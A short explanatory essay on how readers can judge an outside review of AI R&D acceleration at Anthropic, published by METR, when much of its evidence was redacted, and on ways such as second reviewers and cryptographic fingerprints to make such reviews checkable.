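Even an independent outside review can be impossible for readers to check if it relies on a company's internal data. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

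Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publication could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but a reader who doubts METR's estimate can't check whether the evidence supports a different number.

Readers can still use METR's conduct to judge how far to trust it. METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and a reviewer that contradicts the company it is reviewing deserves more trust than one that always agrees. But METR could be honest and still have misread the hidden evidence.

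A second reviewer with the same access would help, especially if Anthropic didn't choose it. Reviewers could also say how much their conclusion depends on each redacted passage. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report immediately, so that anyone can confirm the report is the original if it is released once the evidence is no longer sensitive. Checking a claim of AGI would probably require similar arrangements, because the records of training data, failed attempts and human help are also on the company's computers.
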